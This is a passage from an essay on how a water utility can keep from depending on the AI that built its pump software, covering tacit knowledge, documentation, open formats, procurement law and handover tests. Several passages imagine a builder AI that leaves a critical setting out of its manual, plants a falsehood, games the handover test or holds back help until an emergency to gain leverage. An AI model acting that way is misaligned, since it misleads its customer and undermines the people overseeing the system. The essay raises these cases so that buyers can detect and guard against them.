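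Naur also wanted employers to stop treating programmers as replaceable and to give them permanent positions. A utility that did this for an AI builder would give up replaceability. But he recommended that newcomers learn by working alongside people who already know the program, and a utility can arrange that before handover by having its engineers make real changes while the builder is still there to correct them. If the original team has gone, Naur would rather discard the code and let a new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old code. That advice is easier to follow now that AI has made rewriting cheaper.

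### Details that the builders did not know mattered

Physicists have had similar trouble copying each other's equipment. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that by the summer of 1971 had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and people who moved between them.

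The builders often didn't know which details mattered, so better writing would not have solved the whole problem. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then thought insignificant. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found such electrodes impossible to make. A second British group filed theirs roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

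The physicists also had reasons to withhold information. Collins notes that the early articles were meant to establish who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article never contains enough for anyone else to build the device. Hosts answered visitors' questions, but some volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. One scientist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The most helpful British laboratory was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others.

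This makes the study weaker evidence that documents can't pass on the knowledge, since many of the documents were never meant to. It is better evidence about a builder that wants to stay needed. Such a builder could write a manual with no false statements that omits the one setting that matters. The utility would be unlikely to ask about a setting it had never heard of.

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the historical record and designers' recollections that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people hold but documents don't record. They argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the bomb would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and making it again would partly require reinventing it. Writing in The Independent, they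 recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

The United States later had this problem with Fogbank, a classified material in one of its submarine-launched warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Better records would have helped engineers rebuild the process. But according to Los Alamos, the rebuilt process still made a faulty product, because modern purification removed an impurity that the old process had depended on. Nobody had known about this dependence, so nobody could have recorded it.

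Much of this difficulty disappears when the product is software. A copy of the pump program includes even the lines whose importance the builder failed to notice, which a written description, like that of the laser, could leave out. The utility also takes over working pumps, so it doesn't have to start by building anything from a description. The difficulty returns when the utility replaces part of the system. The program might work only because the old control computer is slow, and fail on a faster one. A complete copy of the computer's disk, including tools and settings as well as code, guards against some of these surprises but not against those in the valves and wiring.

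MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies better to changing software than to copying it. A program remains intact when its designers retire, but the ability to judge proposed changes to it can be lost. A utility's staff can at least test changes cheaply on simulated tanks and so relearn some of what the designers knew.

Collins (2001) uses "tacit" for knowledge that people have not put into words as well as knowledge that they can't. The banister rail is an example of the first kind, since once somebody knew about it, one sentence would have saved the struggling laboratory a lot of trouble. A utility can reduce this kind of gap by asking for more documents and watching where its staff get stuck. Naur's claim is about knowledge that nobody could write down, and if he is right, more documents won't help with it.

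### When an AI writes the documents

All these cases involve human authors, who tend to find documentation dull and stop updating it when the project gets busy. An AI can describe every function in a program and revise the descriptions after each change with little effort. This removes one common reason for poor manuals, but it can leave the utility with more pages than its staff have time to read.

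An AI may also know less about its own program than Naur's programmers knew about theirs. If the supplier keeps no memory of the work, a new session of the same model has to start from the code and the documents, as a stranger would. The builder's advantage over another capable AI could then be fairly small, though it might still guess its own earlier intentions better than a different model would. A supplier that had stored the builder's working notes would have an advantage that the utility lacked, so the utility should ask for those notes and for the instructions its staff gave during the work, which may be the only record of why the east tank has a limit of 60%.

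Some errors in the documents are easier to catch than others. If the manual gives the wrong alarm threshold, an engineer can find the error by checking the code or triggering the alarm. If the manual describes last year's version, the utility can have an AI write a new description from the current code. But that description will repeat any mistakes in the code. If a careless change lowers the limit on the east tank to 40%, the new manual will give 40% as the limit, and the utility will have lost its evidence that anything is wrong. It would be safer to keep the requirements in a separate document that only people can change.

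False reasons are harder to catch. If asked a year later why the program waits 20 seconds, an AI might answer that the delay prevents pressure surges. That is a sensible reason, but it may not be why the delay was added. The engineer would probably be better off with no answer, because a gap in the manual would prompt her to test the delay before relying on it.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems give incomplete accounts of their own reasons. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that they had added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. The models usually didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning. Those models are now old, and answering a test question is very different from designing a pump program. Still, the result is a reason to prefer notes made at the time of a decision to explanations supplied later, and not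 to trust even those notes completely.

A utility can measure the accuracy of its manual by checking a random sample of statements against the running system. If more than 6% of the statements were false, a sample of 50 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors, so a sample without errors is fairly good evidence that the manual is mostly right. It is poor protection against a builder that has planted one important falsehood, because a sample of 50 from a manual of 2,000 statements would include that falsehood only 2.5% of the time. Sampling also cannot reveal what the manual leaves out.

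Documentation can also be accurate without being useful. The documentation that Naur's second compiler team ignored was apparently correct, and it discussed the facilities the team needed. An engineer who checked every sentence would have found nothing wrong, and would have discovered the problem only by asking the team to make a change.

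## Open formats, interfaces and legal rights

An engineer could understand every line of the pump program and still be unable to replace it. The tank records might be in a format that only that program can read, the pump controllers might accept commands only from the builder's software, or the licence might forbid anyone else to change the code. Any of these can cause lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the utility stays with one it would rather leave.

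### Records, commands and code

Suppose the program records the level of the east tank every minute. It could save each reading as a line of plain text with the time, the tank, the level and the unit, such as "2026-03-01 02:00, east tank, 63.5, percent". Or it could save the readings in a compressed format that the builder designed. This would take less space, but a replacement program couldn't separate one reading from the next. The utility could then lose years of records that it needs to plan for a dry summer.

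An open format has a published specification that anyone may use without paying or asking permission. Other programs can read the file, but people may still misunderstand its contents. If a column is headed "adj_7", with no note that its values have already been corrected for a drifting sensor, a new engineer might correct them again. The utility therefore needs a description of each field. A good check is to load the records into a different program and see if it can reproduce last month's alarm report.

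AI has probably weakened this kind of lock-in. The staff know roughly how full the tanks were on many days, and a capable model could use those values to work out an undocumented file layout. It couldn't do this if the builder had encrypted the file and kept the key.

Commands to the pumps raise a similar problem. Under Modbus, a published protocol for industrial equipment, a program can start a pump by writing a value to a numbered location in the controller's memory. Any competent supplier can write software that does this, but the supplier also needs the plant's own list of what each location controls, which shows, for example, that location 12 is the third pump and not a chlorine valve. If the builder had used a private protocol, or had configured the controllers to accept only commands signed with its own key, a new program might be able to read every tank level but not start any pump.

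A published interface can still be protected. Basic Modbus doesn't check who is sending a command, so anyone with access to the plant's network could start a pump. The utility should want a published protocol secured with keys that only it controls.

The third level is the code. Copyright generally lets the owner of a program decide who may copy or change it. A licence might allow the utility to run the pump program but not to alter it or show the source code to another firm. An outside engineer who found the faulty line then couldn't lawfully fix it. A better licence would let the utility change the code, or hire others to change it, and would continue after the contract ended. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so code that an AI wrote with little human direction may have no copyright owner. The supplier could still restrict the utility by contract or withhold the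 source code.

The utility may not need to succeed at all three levels. If it is allowed to study the source code, it can learn the file layout and the command protocol, but not a key that the builder keeps elsewhere. If it has readable records and a published interface, it can commission a new program to replace the old one, even when nobody can understand the old code.

### Terms in US federal contracts

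The US government has made lock-in a standard concern when it buys AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, set the policy for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts renewed since then.

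The memorandum asks agencies to consider lock-in at several points in a purchase. During product demonstrations, they should look for obstacles such as data that would be expensive for another supplier to convert. The solicitation should generally favour proposals that reduce the risk of lock-in. The contract must include terms on lock-in where applicable, such as knowledge transfer from the supplier, portable data and models, transparent licensing and pricing, and rights for the agency to code and models produced under the contract.

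For the pump software, portability would cover the tank records and the rights would cover the code. A footnote mentions interfaces as something agencies can look for when they compare bids. It also suggests favouring suppliers that document their coding languages and test scripts, and suppliers that don't impose minimum spending or tie one product to another. The pricing advice matters because a large discount for staying can keep a customer from switching even when its data is fully open.

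M-25-22 also covers closeout, the end of a contract. As soon as an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the vendor to carry out any terms on continuing rights and access to data and derived products. They should agree on the data format, establish when access might expire, and plan the transfers. Vague contract terms are hard to settle at this stage because the agency may not have a replacement yet, which leaves it with a poor fallback, and the vendor has little future business to protect. Financial regulators similarly expect banks to plan ahead for leaving an important technology supplier.

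The memorandum doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies, to AI that is a component of a national security system, or to common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. For AI-built software, the most important exclusion is AI that a contractor uses incidentally, for example by its own choice.

Suppose a federal agency that runs a dam hires a firm to write ordinary pump software, and the firm has an AI write it. M-25-22 probably doesn't cover the program, because it follows fixed rules, or the AI, because it was the contractor's choice of tool. Yet the agency could become as dependent on that AI as if it had hired the AI directly. Vought expects vendors to use AI in this way and tells agencies to consider requiring disclosure. With disclosure, the agency would know which AI wrote the program, but its rights to the code would still come from general procurement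 rules, under which those rights can depend on who paid for the development.

### A contract clause that narrowed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, spent much of 2026 turning these aims into a standard clause. In March, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed that suppliers provide exports complete enough to rebuild the data and its internal relationships in a separate system. The draft also banned formats that required extra licences or made the customer dependent on a vendor. In contracts for AI capabilities, it covered AI that the contractor only used to do the work, and required disclosure of every such system within 30 days of the award.

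Industry objected to the draft's breadth. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a June version that applied only to large language models. That version kept the portability requirements but added that contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets.

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it took effect on October 19. The clause is a class deviation, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must support export and migration in open or standard machine-readable formats, provide appropriate interfaces,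 and avoid restrictions that would materially hinder a move to another service.

The final clause no longer covers a contractor's internal use of language models if the government neither buys those systems directly nor has access to them. Neither the clause nor M-25-22 therefore applies to a firm that has an AI write a pump program in its own office.

The clause also divides ownership in a way that could leave the buyer without rights to software it needs. The government owns custom developments made for it. But Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out that contractors keep their existing software, scripts, workflows, documentation and know-how, even if they improve these during the work. Under similar terms, a utility might own a pump program that fails without the supplier's private library of scripts. The utility would need a licence to the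 library that continued after the contract ended.

At closeout, the contractor must delete the government's data and custom developments, including backups and the weights of fine-tuned models, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Unusually for a replaceability norm, this takes something from the supplier as well as giving something to the customer. Deletion could also destroy the only good copy, so a utility with such a clause should load its export into another system and run that system for a while before letting the supplier delete anything. The utility would still depend largely on the supplier's own record as evidence that the deletion took place.

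### What agencies have learned from buying AI

Buyers can get good contract terms only if they know what to ask for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, and none had a policy requiring it. Under M-25-22, GSA was to build a shared repository for resources such as standard contract language, but the four agencies weren't prepared to contribute to it. Officials told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

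Suppliers probably have an advantage in negotiations over lock-in, because a large supplier signs such contracts all the time and can remember which terms cost it money, while a buyer without records starts again with each purchase. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, retired a suicide-prevention tool in 2023 without documenting what the department had learned, although it had several other AI acquisitions for the same purpose.

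Missing legal rights can cause lock-in whatever the file format. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial images, but it couldn't share the results with its federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract.

Officials on Maven, a military program for finding potential targets in images, had more success. They held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers, program staff and contracting staff, and wrote more specific terms into later contracts, though they still wanted more training. A buyer can usually replace an algorithm more easily than ten years of records, and some officials on the more established projects told GAO that owning the data should take priority over acquiring the algorithms.

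Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services. If a water utility rents its pump program as a service and never holds a copy, a right to change the code is of little use. When the contract ends, the utility is left with the records it has exported and the controllers it can still command, so it should negotiate hardest over those.

The best time to negotiate license terms is before the operator depends on the system. Army officials told GAO about proposals to charge around $300,000 per vehicle per year to license AI for a new combat vehicle, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army rejected the price and began looking for cheaper licensing. This would have been harder if the vehicles had already been in service and relied on that software to aim.

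### Leaving a cloud provider and replacing a part

The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers of most software services must offer open interfaces and export data in a common machine-readable format. These rules have applied since September 2025, and from January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

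A utility that kept its tank records in a commercial cloud service would benefit from this. It would benefit less if the provider had built the service mainly for that utility, because the Act exempts custom-built services from some of the duties, including the ban on switching charges. The Act also gives customers no right to the provider's own source code.

A US statute on modular open systems applies much earlier in a system's life. Major weapons programmes approved since the start of 2019 must, as far as practicable, use designs that let the military add, remove or replace major components over time. Interfaces between these components should follow widely supported standards where suitable ones exist. The statute therefore covers some national security systems that M-25-22 leaves out.

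| Rule | Point at which it applies | Records | Interfaces | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Purchase and closeout of federal AI contracts | Portability terms | A possible criterion for comparing bids | Rights to code produced under the contract |
| GSA's final clause | Contracts for language-model systems | Export in open or standard formats | Appropriate interfaces for migration | Government owns custom work, supplier keeps earlier software |
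| EU Data Act | Customer's departure from a cloud service | Export in a common format | Open interfaces for most software services | No right to the provider's code |
| US modular systems law | Design of major weapons | Not its main subject | Standard interfaces between major components | Not its main subject |

The modular approach would suit the water utility well. If the alarm program and the pump program exchanged only a few documented messages, the utility could replace the alarm program without changing the pump program or reading the old alarm code. But modules reduce the supplier's leverage only if someone else can supply each part.

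### Whether the rules lead to switching

There is little evidence so far that these rules have changed how often customers switch. GAO's review can't show whether M-25-22 has done so, because the 44 contracts and agreements it analysed date from September 2018 to February 2025, before the memorandum existed. GAO also chose its 13 cases for variety, so they don't represent federal purchases in general. Three of the 13 systems have since been retired, which is evidence that agencies can stop using an AI system but not that they can move its work to another supplier. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is also poor evidence about portability terms, since it followed a dispute with the supplier. The Data Act's switching rules and GSA's clause are too new to have much of a record.

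The switching rate might be a misleading measure. A supplier that knows its customer can leave may lower its price or improve its service, and the customer then has no reason to go. A better test would compare renewal prices for customers with portability rights and similar customers without them. This would be hard to do fairly, because buyers who negotiate good exit terms are probably better at negotiating prices too.

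### Rights without the skill to use them

The strongest evidence about these rights comes from cases where they were missing. GAO found that the Department of Defense reported lower readiness and higher costs for weapons when it lacked the data rights it needed. This makes it plausible that the rights are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed (the four above and the Department of Commerce) reported limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials working on a system for processing benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier. An agency in that position could require a supplier to hand over the source code but have nobody who could change it.

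Sharing code may help a little, because more people then have a lawful copy and one of them may know how to repair it. A companion memorandum to M-25-22 requires agencies to share custom-developed AI code with the rest of the federal government, with limited exceptions, according to the National Law Review. A town's water utility has no such group to turn to unless it shares software with other utilities.

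The utility could have ten years of readable tank records, a full list of controller locations, and a permanent licence to change the code. These may hardly raise its fallback value if its only programmer has retired and no outside firm knows the plant. Naur's second compiler team had skilled programmers as well as the code, but still struggled to change it well.

The utility should still secure the rights first. It can hire and train an engineer later at roughly the market price, but a supplier it already depends on will set its own price for a licence.

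## Testing whether outsiders can maintain the system

A utility that has the code, the manual and the right to use them can test whether they are enough by asking independent maintainers to maintain the system. Independent maintainers are engineers who had no part in building the system and have no access to the builder. The utility's own engineers are a poor choice because they may have learned things during the work that nobody wrote down. If they passed, the utility couldn't tell how much they had relied on the code and manual and how much on memory.

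### A test for the pump software

Suppose the utility borrows four engineers from other towns for a week. Two of them are the newcomers. They get the handover package, a blank computer and a simulator of the tanks and pumps, so their mistakes can't affect the real water supply. The utility blocks the builder's model on their network, including new sessions of it. The newcomers may use another company's AI only if the utility has settled for the assisted version of the requirement.

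The other two engineers are the reference team. They do the same tasks with the same materials, but they may ask the builder for help. The gap in performance between the two teams is an estimate of what the builder's help is worth, which is V − F in the leverage formula.

The newcomers first rebuild the program from its source code on the blank computer. The utility then feeds a week of recorded tank levels to both the rebuilt program and the one the builder delivered, and compares the commands they send to the pumps. If the commands differ, the build instructions may be incomplete, or the delivered program may not have been built from the delivered source code.

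Next the newcomers repair a fault. Someone outside both teams plants it in a copy of the program and describes only the symptom, as an operator would: the third pump starts and stops every few minutes at night. The cause might be that the pump's start and stop levels are now almost the same. The newcomers have to trace the symptom to the line of code responsible and correct it.

Last, they add a feature, such as a new well with a legal limit on how much water the utility may draw from it each day. This is the most demanding task, because the newcomers have to fit the well into a design they didn't choose. Naur's second compiler team had trouble with this kind of task. The newcomers should add the feature to the program they have just repaired, so that problems caused by a bad repair can show up.

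The utility should record errors as well as time, and it shouldn't let the teams decide when they have succeeded. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that AI coding agents declare a job done once their own tests pass, even when those tests miss a mistake. Human engineers may do this too. The study's remedy was to run hidden tests after every job. One of the utility's hidden tests could check that the east tank still keeps its 60% reserve for the hospital after the new well comes into use. A team that broke the reserve would have done worse than one that kept it, even if it finished hours sooner.

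The newcomers should also write down every question the package didn't answer. This list may be more useful than the times. If both ask why the program waits 20 seconds before starting a second pump, the builder can still explain, and the utility can add the answer to the manual. A fair test of the improved manual would need two new people.

Engineers who watched the builder at work could take the test as a separate group, preferably without advance notice. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers a useful model, an experiment comparing people's understanding of code they wrote themselves, code they produced with a language model and code they had never seen. The experimenters did not mention the comprehension task at first, because participants who expected it might have studied the code harder than usual.

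A utility could rehearse the test cheaply with AI agents before using human newcomers, who can each come to the system fresh only once. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes an experiment that stopped programming tasks partway through and had a new agent take over with one of four views of the earlier work, for a total of 2,172 runs across three successor models. A utility could use the same design to remove one document at a time from the handover package and see which ones the new agents need. People might need different documents, though.

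### Secret tasks and repeated tests

A builder that knows the test tasks in advance can prepare the package for them. If it knew that the newcomers would add a well, it could document wells thoroughly and leave the rest of the program unexplained. The utility would then know that outsiders can add a well, but not whether they can maintain the rest of the system. This could happen even if the builder had no plan to stay indispensable, because an AI that knows how its customer will judge the work may aim to do well by that measure.

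The utility should therefore choose the tasks after the builder has delivered the package and can no longer change it. It could draw them at random from a long list of repairs and changes that similar utilities have needed. The builder might know the whole list, but preparing for all of it would be much like writing a good package. Whoever plants the faults shouldn't ask the builder's model to invent them, because a new session may well think of the same faults that the builder expected and covered in the manual. The utility should also retire each task after use, since the builder sees the tasks when it helps the reference team.

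A pass applies only to the version the newcomers worked on. A year later the staff may have made a dozen changes without updating the manual. The result can also go out of date when nobody touches the program. If the build downloads a component from a supplier's website and the supplier withdraws it, the rebuild will fail even though no file in the package has changed. The utility should repeat the test after each large change and at regular intervals in between. It will need different engineers each time, because the previous ones will already know the system.

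### People who took over AI-assisted code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a similar handover experiment on a much larger scale from October 2024 to January 2025. Of 449 volunteers, 151 completed a programming task with a solution that passed the acceptance tests, and 95% of those 151 were professional developers. They worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines.

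In Phase 1, participants added a feature to RecipeFinder. The researchers collected 39 valid solutions from people who used AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and 37 from people who used none. In Phase 2, 75 new participants each extended one of these solutions without any AI. The researchers assigned them at random, 40 to AI-assisted code and 35 to code written without AI.

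| Measure in Phase 2 | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Mean code quality (CodeHealth, from 1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI help in Phase 1 had no effect on the successors. None of the four p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. People who inherited AI-assisted code were 37 minutes faster at the median, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Being 38 minutes slower would be a delay of more than a fifth, so the results are compatible with either a large advantage or a moderate handicap.

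Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the likely effect. Under a neutral assumption, there was a 76% probability that AI use by a habitual user had made the successor faster. Under a pessimistic assumption, the probability fell to about 38%, so the data were too weak to show whether AI use had this effect. The result for quality was more stable. After the successor had changed it, code from habitual AI users scored about 0.10 points higher on the CodeHealth scale, a small improvement.

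In Phase 1, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for AI users than for the others. The researchers gave AI to people who already liked working with it, so part of this difference could be due to the people themselves. If AI did save time, it apparently did so without making things much harder for the people who took over the code.

The experiment was less likely to detect a small drawback. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in Phase 2. With 75, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The chance was 57% for a medium difference of 0.5 and 17% for a small one of 0.2. The times were also rough, because almost half of all participants took breaks or worked in several sittings, and many of them later estimated their own hours.

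The task was also small. One Phase 2 participant thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes. A competent developer can read most of a 2,500-line program in an afternoon, so the experiment barely tested the concern that an AI will write more code than the people who take over can read. One Phase 1 participant did use AI to add 10,788 lines, but the typical AI-assisted solution added 123, compared with 166 without AI.

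Borg works for CodeScene, the company that makes the CodeHealth metric, and three of his co-authors work for a consultancy that sells AI-accelerated software delivery. They preregistered their design and published the data, and measuring completion time doesn't require CodeHealth, so the conflict of interest matters mostly for the finding on quality.

The comparison covers only people who finished, which is a more serious gap for a water utility. Borg and colleagues assigned 225 people to Phase 2, and a third of them submitted a valid solution. Many of the rest may never have opened the code, as happened in Phase 1. But if AI-assisted code had caused more people to give up, the finishing times would not show it. A utility cares more about whether a newcomer can repair the pumps at all than about how quickly, so its own test should count the people who fail.

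In the experiment, one participant claimed to have finished Phase 2 in under 30 minutes, while the slowest took 13 hours. With two engineers in each team, the gap between teams in the utility's test could easily depend on who was in each one. The utility can reduce this problem by having each team do some tasks with the builder and others without. It can also set fixed limits. If the tanks hold 14 hours of water, a 20-hour repair is a failure regardless of how the other team did.

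### Code that agents wrote alone

The AI users in *Echoes of AI* worked with the assistants of late 2024, and most of them directed the assistant closely. An autonomous agent takes a request, writes and tests the code, and reports that it has finished, so no person may ever have understood the result. The utility needs to know whether human newcomers can maintain such code, and there doesn't yet seem to be an experiment like Borg and colleagues' that tests this.

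The closest experiments use agents as the maintainers. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took 1,377 programming problems from existing benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the relevant functions. An agent rewrote them, and the researchers kept only the versions that passed the tests of the original behaviour. They then had an agent attempt the real follow-on problem twice, starting once from the agent's code and once from the original developers' code.

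The agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, the share of problems solved fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. They did better on agent-written code in three cases, including a gain of 6.2 points, but that result came from only 16 problems. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

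Patel and colleagues also found that standard measures of complexity generally didn't explain the gap between the two kinds of code. Small differences in behaviour, such as how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, were better predictors. For example, a pump program might accept a negative tank level where the original would have raised an alarm, and existing tests wouldn't reveal the difference until someone added a new sensor. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that judges maintainability by a quality score, including the CodeHealth result, and a reason for the utility to rely on trials in which newcomers do real tasks.

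Newer models seem to do better. Cuadron and Gupta at Amazon turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent handled the requests in order, each in a fresh conversation, working on the code left by the earlier ones. In a separate comparison, agents handled the same request on human code and on agent code that had passed all its tests. For every model, the two success rates differed by less than four percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time on human code and 95.9% on agent code.

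Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents failed requests about twice as often when building on code with an unnoticed mistake as when building on clean code. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from about 96% to 61% when three or more earlier requests had failed. The ten agents tested completed an average of 51% of the chains of requests. They were also poor at finding mistakes. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

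For the utility, the hidden tests therefore matter more than who wrote the program. An AI-written pump program thoroughly checked by independent tests may be nearly as good a base for a second AI as a human-written one. But if nobody checks the second AI's repairs, a test of the original version will soon be a poor guide to the current one.

A replacement AI can also do damage that shows only after several changes. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, presents 100 long maintenance tasks built from 68 real projects. Each task covers an average of 233 days of a project's history. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Only two models,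 both Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

These tasks measure how well agents maintain software that began as human code, so they don't measure how well anyone can maintain software written by agents. Chen and colleagues compared the code itself and found that code from all 20 models scored below the human developers' code on a maintainability index, although 15 of the models followed surface conventions such as naming rules more closely. The index is another measure of complexity, and such measures explained little in the experiment by Patel and colleagues.

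*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before there are results. Coppola and colleagues plan a larger comparison, drawing on a collection of 628,000 reported issues. They will have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, then compare the agents' fixes with the originals. They expect the agents' code to be harder to maintain. They will measure the code with analysis tools, so the study will not show whether a person can take it over.

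It isn't clear how far results with agents apply to people. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which the principles that make code easier for people to maintain also appeared to help agents. If the same things help both, then code that agents struggle with is probably hard for people too. An agent's success is a less reliable sign that people will succeed, because an agent may do well on a program that is too big for the utility's engineer to read. The experiments with agents are therefore fairly good evidence about the assisted requirement and much weaker evidence about the unaided one.

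*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that human developers do about 83% of the maintenance on agent-written files in open-source projects. So people can evidently change such code, at least while agents are around to help. The study also found that developers change agent-written files less often than human-written ones. The files may be stable, but according to the study, people may also rarely use them, or avoid them because they are hard to understand.

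*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that programmers who worked with agents understood the resulting code less well, which may limit their ability to extend it on their own. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, those who automatically accepted the agent's changes understood the code less well than those who reviewed each file. Like the utility's staff, and unlike newcomers, the participants were involved while the code was being written. If even the people who commissioned the code understand it poorly, the utility can't count on its staff to fill the gaps in the manual.

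### Open-source projects that lost their developers

Open-source software provides a natural test, because its developers often leave without arranging a handover and anyone may lawfully take over the code. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) examined about 1,900 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In about one in six, the few people who had written most of the code had stopped contributing. About four in ten of these projects survived because new main developers took over.

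The figure shows that outsiders can take over a system whose makers have gone, often without a package written for them. The 40% is not the chance that a given outsider will succeed. Some of the other projects may have been abandoned because a better program had replaced them and nobody wanted to continue, whereas a utility pays its engineers and doesn't depend on volunteers being interested. But a popular project has thousands of users who might step in, some of whom already know the code, and the town's pump program has no such users.

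Avelino and colleagues asked the new maintainers what had stood in their way. The main answers were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the project's official copy. The code itself was not among the main obstacles, but the survey included only people who had succeeded, so it missed anyone who had failed because of the code. A utility can prevent the permissions problem by holding the master credentials to its own code from the start.

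### What a pass shows about leverage

The utility can use the repair times from the test to estimate the fallback value, F. Suppose the software is worth 100 a year to the utility with the builder's help. The utility expects five repairs a year, and a typical repair takes the reference team one day and the newcomers four. If each day of delay costs 2, losing the builder would cost 5 × 3 × 2, or 30 a year. F is then 70, and the builder's leverage is 15. If a better manual cut the newcomers' time to two days, F would rise to 90 and the leverage would fall to 5.

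The result can help the utility even if F stays the same. A utility that has never tried to manage alone may give in to a demand because it expects to lose 60, when it would actually lose 10. It is less likely to make this mistake after watching two strangers repair the program.

The estimate holds only if the utility could get similar people when it needed them. The borrowed engineers go home at the end of the week, and if the other towns would not lend them again, or would take a month to agree, the utility's fallback is much worse than the test suggests. To secure help in advance, the utility could sign a standing agreement with the other towns or hire one of the engineers who passed.

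A few passes are also weak evidence. If newcomers succeed at all five tasks, the true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. After 20 successes out of 20, the limit is about 14%. A small utility will never run enough tasks to show that failure is rare, but several utilities with the same software could pool their results.

Rare emergencies are even harder to test for. A flood might damage half the sensors while the town needs every pump, putting 500 at stake within a day. The utility would save all of it with the builder's help but only 100 alone. If such a flood has a 1% chance each year, it lowers the average fallback value by only 4, and a test built from ordinary repairs would miss it. But a builder that waited for the flood before bargaining could ask for half of the 400 that its help was worth that day. The utility should include simulated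 floods in the test, but it can simulate only the emergencies that somebody has thought of. Staff who can run the pumps by hand provide some protection against the others.

Suppliers might also tune their systems to the test. If many customers used a similar one, AI companies would probably train their models to produce packages that pass. Most of this would be welcome, since the utility wants a package that helps strangers with typical repairs. But a builder that meant to stay indispensable could also pass the test by making the program clear wherever newcomers usually work and obscure only in a part that seldom needs attention, such as the routine that restarts the pumps after a total power failure.

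Tasks drawn from past repairs would rarely touch that routine. For some tasks, the utility could instead pick files at random and ask the newcomers to explain and change each one. As with sampling statements from the manual, picking 10 files out of 200 would probably miss the one obscure file, but picking 10 out of 20 would have an even chance of including it.

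## Second builders and rotation

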